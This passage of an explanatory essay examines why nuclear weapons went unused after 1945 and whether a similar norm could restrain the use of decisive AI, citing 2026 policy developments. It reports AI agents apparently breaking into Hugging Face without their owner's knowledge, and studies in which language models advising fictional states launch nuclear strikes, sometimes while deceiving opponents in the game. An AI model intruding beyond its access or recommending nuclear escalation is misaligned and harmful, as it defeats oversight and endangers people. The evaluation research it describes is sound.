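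This account fits the 1950s well. Eisenhower and Dulles knew the norm, disputed it for years and failed to change it, which is hard to describe as either obedience or indifference. But Goddard and Larkin concede that, on their view, a norm has no determinate effect on outcomes, because the effect depends on who wins the argument. Their theory can therefore fit almost any history. It also means that researchers must tell five mechanisms apart using ten overlapping cases, which were barely enough to tell two apart.

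### Luck and survivorship

All these explanations assume that non-use was more than luck. In an essay on the ethics of deterrence, Weiner (2023) observes that people usually tell the history of nuclear accidents and misunderstandings as if the system "fails safe", with cooler heads prevailing, safeguards working, and leaders falling back on non-use. She takes the alternative view, that coincidence prevented the disasters, from the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas. *The unbearable lightness of luck* warns that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that the Cuban missile crisis turned toward resolution only when both leaders began to fear losing control of it.

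The absence of nuclear use since 1945 rules out a very high annual risk but is consistent with a worrying one, which supports the sceptics. If the chance of use were 1 per cent every year, the world would still have a 44 per cent chance of getting through 81 years without any. At 2 per cent a year, that chance would be 19 per cent.

Survivorship bias makes the record look even safer. If the Cuban crisis had ended in nuclear war, there might be few historians left to study it and few archives for them to read. Everyone who looks back on the nuclear age lives in a world where the worst did not happen, and this would be true whether the danger had been small or large. Gavin adds that nuclear weapons helped create the dangers they supposedly contained, since the Cuban crisis could not have happened without nuclear missiles.

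The survivorship argument is weaker for limited wars, because plenty of historians would have survived to record the use of one atomic bomb on Chinese troops in 1950. Accidents also matter less there, because using a bomb in Korea or Vietnam would have required a deliberate order. Luck still mattered in those wars when the front held or the enemy settled before a president had to choose. In her book, Tannenwald allows for luck, calling the taboo the "fortuitous outcome" of muddling through.

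### Whether costs are independent of norms

Defenders of the taboo object to using it to explain only what fear, utility and luck cannot. Tannenwald argues that deterrence theory assumes leaders know which consequences are unacceptable but does not explain how they know. A president who held back for fear of the world's revulsion was weighing consequences, but the norm had created that revulsion. Larkin and Goddard (2025) make the same point in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, arguing that even a leader who cares only about results has to act within what others consider legitimate or face the consequences.

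This reply is convincing for damage to reputation and alliances, but much less so for physical obstacles. The risk of Soviet bombs on Tokyo would have been a reason for restraint whatever anyone thought of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald also claims that her explanation captures more of the evidence because it allows for material interests, while a purely materialist one does not allow for norms. That is true, but a broader theory will always fit more of the evidence, and the fit is less impressive when the theory rules out so little.

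She thinks that without the norm the United States would probably have used nuclear weapons during the Cold War. If she is right, it would more likely have used them in the Taiwan Strait in 1958 than in Korea in 1950 or the Vietnamese jungle, because by 1958 it had plenty of bombs and the airfields it would have struck were fixed targets. But Khrushchev threatened to retaliate, so even there the norm was not the only thing restraining Eisenhower.

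## Whether similar norms could restrain decisive AI

No American president after 1945 had to decide on a nuclear strike that promised large gains with almost no risk of retaliation. Some researchers think artificial intelligence could give a leader a similar choice. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Decisive AI, which nobody has yet, would let its holder overpower or coerce rivals who have no effective way to respond.

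### What using it would mean

Exploding a nuclear weapon over an enemy clearly counts as using it, but using decisive AI could mean several things. A state might disable a rival's forces by blinding its radars, finding its submarines or breaking into the networks that carry its launch orders. It might show a rival what it could do and demand concessions. It might also seek political control, at home or abroad, by shaping what people read or by watching them so closely that no opposition could organise.

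*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that AI could give a state. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI.) With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it would no longer need to fear nuclear retaliation. AI might make this possible by making the ocean transparent so that submarines could not hide, by locating every mobile missile launcher, or by running a missile defence that stopped any missiles that survived a first strike.

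They also expect superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to speed up the invention of every later weapon. They compare a country that alone had it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because smallpox and many thousands of indigenous allies also helped Cortés.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a small lead in the best models would lead to military domination. He asks why anyone should treat AI models as decisive and ignore manufacturing, energy, engineers, alliances and logistics. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, the United States might not be able to control it. Trump was less sceptical when he opposed a slowdown in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

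### A lead of seven months

Chinese AI companies were about six or seven months behind American ones in 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. In an invented example, country A is seven months ahead of country B, and A's newest AI has found a way to disable B's 300 nuclear missiles.

If the method disables each missile with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance of disabling all 300 is p^300. A method that works 99 per cent of the time has only a 5 per cent chance of disabling them all, and on average three missiles would survive. At 99.9 per cent, the chance rises to 74 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of facing no retaliation, A needs a method that works about 99.98 per cent of the time.

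Software failures are seldom independent. A single flaw might give A access to all 300 missiles, and a single repair might shut A out of all of them. This makes both complete success and complete failure more likely than the formula implies. A also cannot test the method on B's missiles without risking discovery, so A's leader would have to rely on estimates from the AI and its developers.

A would also have limited time to act, because in seven months B's AI should be as good as A's is now, and may find and repair the flaw. Advocates of preventive war in the 1940s felt the same pressure. Secrecy would give A longer. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A government that meant to use its AI decisively would therefore have good reason to hide it. Voters and allies who did not know about the AI could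 not object to its use, just as Americans could not object to the use of the atomic bomb in 1945.

A might keep an advantage even after B's models caught up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage over China is in computing power, where the US leads by about nine to one. With nine times as many chips of the same quality, a country could run roughly nine times as many copies of an equally good AI to do research or support its armed forces.

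Suppose A moves in stages. In the first month its AI reads B's military networks, which is ordinary espionage. In the second the AI leaves hidden code there for later, as states already do. In the fourth it switches off one radar for an hour. In the fifth A tells B that it can disable the missiles and demands a disputed island, and in the sixth A disables them. Nobody has died, and it is hard to say at which stage A "used" decisive AI. A norm against using it would have to make clear to A's leader which of these steps are forbidden.

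### How the nuclear case differs

The clear line that Schelling described separates nuclear from conventional weapons, and American officials have deliberately protected it. Tannenwald recounts in *The Great Unraveling* that Robert McNamara argued against a neutron bomb in 1965. He granted that such weapons might be useful, but thought the United States should not acquire them simply to break down the distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear war. AI, by contrast, improves by degrees, and armies were using it long before anyone thought it might be decisive. A norm about AI would probably need a narrower line, such as a rule against interfering with another country's nuclear command.

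The horror of nuclear weapons was also visible, in photographs of Hiroshima and in the sick crew of the *Lucky Dragon*. An AI attack that disabled missiles would leave nothing comparable to photograph and might look humane. An attack on a country's power and water supplies, though, would kill people slowly, as happened in Iraq after the 1991 bombing. If killing fewer civilians makes a weapon more usable, an attack that killed nobody would be the most usable. Revulsion at nuclear weapons might even make an AI attack seem like the decent alternative.

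Violations are also harder to attribute, and other states cannot punish a violation if they do not know who committed it. Eisenhower thought he might send aircraft to Dien Bien Phu and "deny it forever", but he could hardly have denied an atomic explosion. An attack on a computer network can stay secret, and even the owner of the AI that carried it out may not know about it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it discovered only on 20 July that the agents were probably its own.

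Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable AI. Agreement should be easier among so few, but private companies sell access to their models, and anyone can download the publicly released ones. Only one party could hold a decisive advantage, so nobody of equal strength would be left to enforce a norm against its use.

The nuclear taboo took a decade or two to develop, after people had seen what the weapon did to two cities. A norm against decisive AI may have less time to form, since the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and A's lead in the example lasts seven months. People may also have no chance to learn from the first decisive use of AI. If it gave the winner lasting control, nobody could organise protests like those that followed the hydrogen bomb tests.

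Two other conditions apply better to AI. Presidents could avoid using nuclear weapons partly because they had alternatives, such as the Berlin airlift and the naval escorts at Quemoy. A leader ahead in AI would also have alternatives, such as using the AI for defence or bargaining from strength. These alternatives would be less reassuring if the leader expected a rival to gain decisive AI soon and show no restraint.

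Fear of retaliation would also restrain a leader with only subnuclear dominance, because the rival would still have nuclear weapons that the leader could not reach. A strategic monopoly would remove that fear, leaving a norm as almost the only restraint.

### Building a norm on purpose

The case for trying anyway is that diplomats, scientists, churches and non-aligned governments helped build the nuclear taboo, partly against the wishes of the strongest state. Campaigners for an AI norm could learn from their example and start earlier than they did. States have also banned a weapon before it became common in war, when they agreed in 1995 to prohibit lasers designed to blind soldiers.

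The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a closer precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to leave themselves largely undefended against the other's missiles, and so gave up one way of escaping retaliation. Tannenwald describes it as essentially an agreement not to strike first with strategic weapons. An agreement not to seek a strategic monopoly through AI would have the same purpose. But the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and Russia strongly objected to the missile defences that followed. Inspectors can also find a missile defence site far more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing.

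The main argument against a similar norm taking hold for AI is that its military use is already normal. The American armed forces have used AI to analyse drone video since 2017, and some Ukrainian drones steer themselves on the final approach to a target. Truman told his officials in 1948 that the atomic bomb "isn't a military weapon", but it would be hard to persuade generals that the same is true of AI. The burden of proof is also on those who want restraint, as it was on the scientists who objected to bombing Hiroshima.

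Realist political scientists would argue that norms reflect the distribution of power. On this view, Tannenwald explains, norms shift when power shifts. A strategic monopoly would be an extreme shift, so a realist would expect any agreement against it to collapse when it was needed. The history of the taboo only partly answers this objection. Weaker states and ordinary people did put pressure on the United States, but they could do so because it needed their bases, votes and friendship. A country with decisive AI might not need that support.

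These objections are strongest against a general norm of not using decisive AI, because nobody could say exactly what it forbids. A norm against particular acts is more promising. For example, governments could condemn attacks on nuclear command systems before anyone was able to win a war with such attacks. A state that broke this norm would at least know it had, and other states might know too.

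### Stopping a rival before it wins

Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance instead of relying on the winner's restraint. A state could secretly corrupt the training of a new model or, in the extreme case, bomb a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that something like this already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what goes on inside.

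Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would punish a rival's attempt to acquire decisive AI, because they could not safely wait to see how its owner behaved. This is less like the nuclear taboo, which allows possession, than like General Groves's 1946 idea of destroying the atomic plants of untrusted countries.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising because each side would slow the other down instead of speeding up its own work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most things people can.) But the paper warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or disrupt, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. The paper also says deterrence probably couldn't stop progress permanently.

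In the example, B would also have to discover A's secret project within a few months and judge that it had gone too far. If B was wrong, it might start a war over a commercial data centre. Sabotage would also make it normal for states to attack each other's computer systems, which a norm against decisive AI would need to forbid.

### A lead for the democracies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the technology's benefits with countries that joined. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the West without a serious rival.

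In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei put more weight on limits. He wanted democracies to renounce the worst abuses of powerful AI at home, such as mass surveillance and propaganda, and then use that precedent to build an international taboo against them. This is the most direct attempt by the head of an AI company to draw on the nuclear taboo. The proposed taboo would forbid particular uses of AI but leave democracies free to keep a large military lead.

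By September Amodei had become more worried about the speed of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside the companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

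Critics attacked the plan from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Parrack and ChinaTalk both think the United States could slow down without losing its lead. If they are right, Leavy's objection is weaker, but the *Global Times*'s is stronger because the slowdown would leave American dominance in place.

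Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage in AI. The Soviet Union faced an American nuclear monopoly when the Baruch Plan was proposed, and it kept building its own bomb. The United States did not attack during the monopoly, but it also had too few bombs to win quickly. This record gives a rival little reason to rely on American restraint if the United States has a weapon that could win quickly.

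Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an argument that lets it keep building AI. That does not make the argument wrong, and the outside evaluators Amodei calls for would make his company easier to check.

### The restraints of 2026

Governments have made some promises about military AI. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on its responsible use, which more than 50 states have endorsed. The declaration is not legally binding, and China has not joined. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This promise sets the clearest limit of those made so far, but it would not stop a human leader from ordering an AI attack on another country's missiles.

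In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular exchange that it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The incident channel could reduce the danger that one government mistakes a runaway AI agent for an attack. The talks do not themselves limit how either country uses AI, but they might eventually produce a shared list of forbidden acts.

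A few days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and covers how companies manage their AI, so a president who used a decisive AI lead against another country would not break it.

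AI companies have also set limits on military customers, and some have removed them. OpenAI dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google withdrew its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. A company that tries to withhold AI from its own government has much less power than Truman had when he chose to keep the bombs in civilian hands in 1948, and the government can turn to a competitor.

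### Do AI models share the taboo?

Leaders may ask AI models for advice in a crisis, so it matters whether the models have learned the taboo from the human writing they are trained on. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie.

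At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used them in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The models wrote about the line between conventional and nuclear weapons as a distinct threshold, but they still crossed it. They rarely chose all-out nuclear war. It happened three times, and in two of those cases a simulated accident had turned a smaller attack by GPT-5.2 into a full one.

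Payne concludes that the taboo did not impede nuclear escalation, but his rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. Payne told players in some scenarios that their opportunity might not come again, and he set a deadline in many. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne had no human players for comparison, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates. His results show that these models would break the taboo to win a game, which is less alarming than breaking it in a war but still undesirable in an adviser.

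Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested eight models without a game. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked the models to recommend one of a few options. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country involved and adding sentences about threats to its survival. They gave each prompt to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

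Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. They were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10 per cent when advising the United States.

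Jensen and colleagues consider the low rate of use consistent with the taboo, but it is equally consistent with answers based on an expectation that a nuclear strike would be useless or would bring retaliation. Historians face the same problem in explaining why presidents have not used nuclear weapons. Each prompt was also a single multiple-choice question in English, with no opponent to respond. The researchers did not ask human experts the same questions, so nobody knows whether 2 per cent is high or low by human standards.

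*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests language models in a situation the United States has never faced, in which a nuclear strike would certainly win and nobody could retaliate. Nine models advised Alpha, a fictional nuclear power, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. Depending on the version, Alpha was losing, level or already winning. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win and did not mention morality or civilians. Touchent ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table shows the percentage of runs in which five of the models launched a nuclear strike.

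| Model | Losing, English | Losing, Japanese | Level, English | Level, Japanese | Winning, English | Winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 90 | 93 | 17 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |

GPT-5.2 and four models not in the table launched most of the time in every language, even when Alpha had already won. The Claude models launched less often, and using Japanese reduced their launches further. In the already-won game with an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English, but in 37 per cent when he told it to reason in Japanese.

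Touchent's suggested explanation is that Japanese writing about the bomb carries memories of its victims. However, the word "Hiroshima" appeared in Japanese only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning. Prompts in French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches in the already-won game from 40 per cent to none, although France has never suffered a nuclear attack. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so small differences in wording may have contributed. He also presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because some models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use.

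In English, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 already-won games in which it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. A taboo could explain this difference, but the moral language may not have caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasons and its decision together.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs, used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games, and recommended using them in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen's escalation questions. Only Touchent and Payne had told it to win. A leader who asked such a model how to win would be giving it much the same instruction, and would probably get similar advice.
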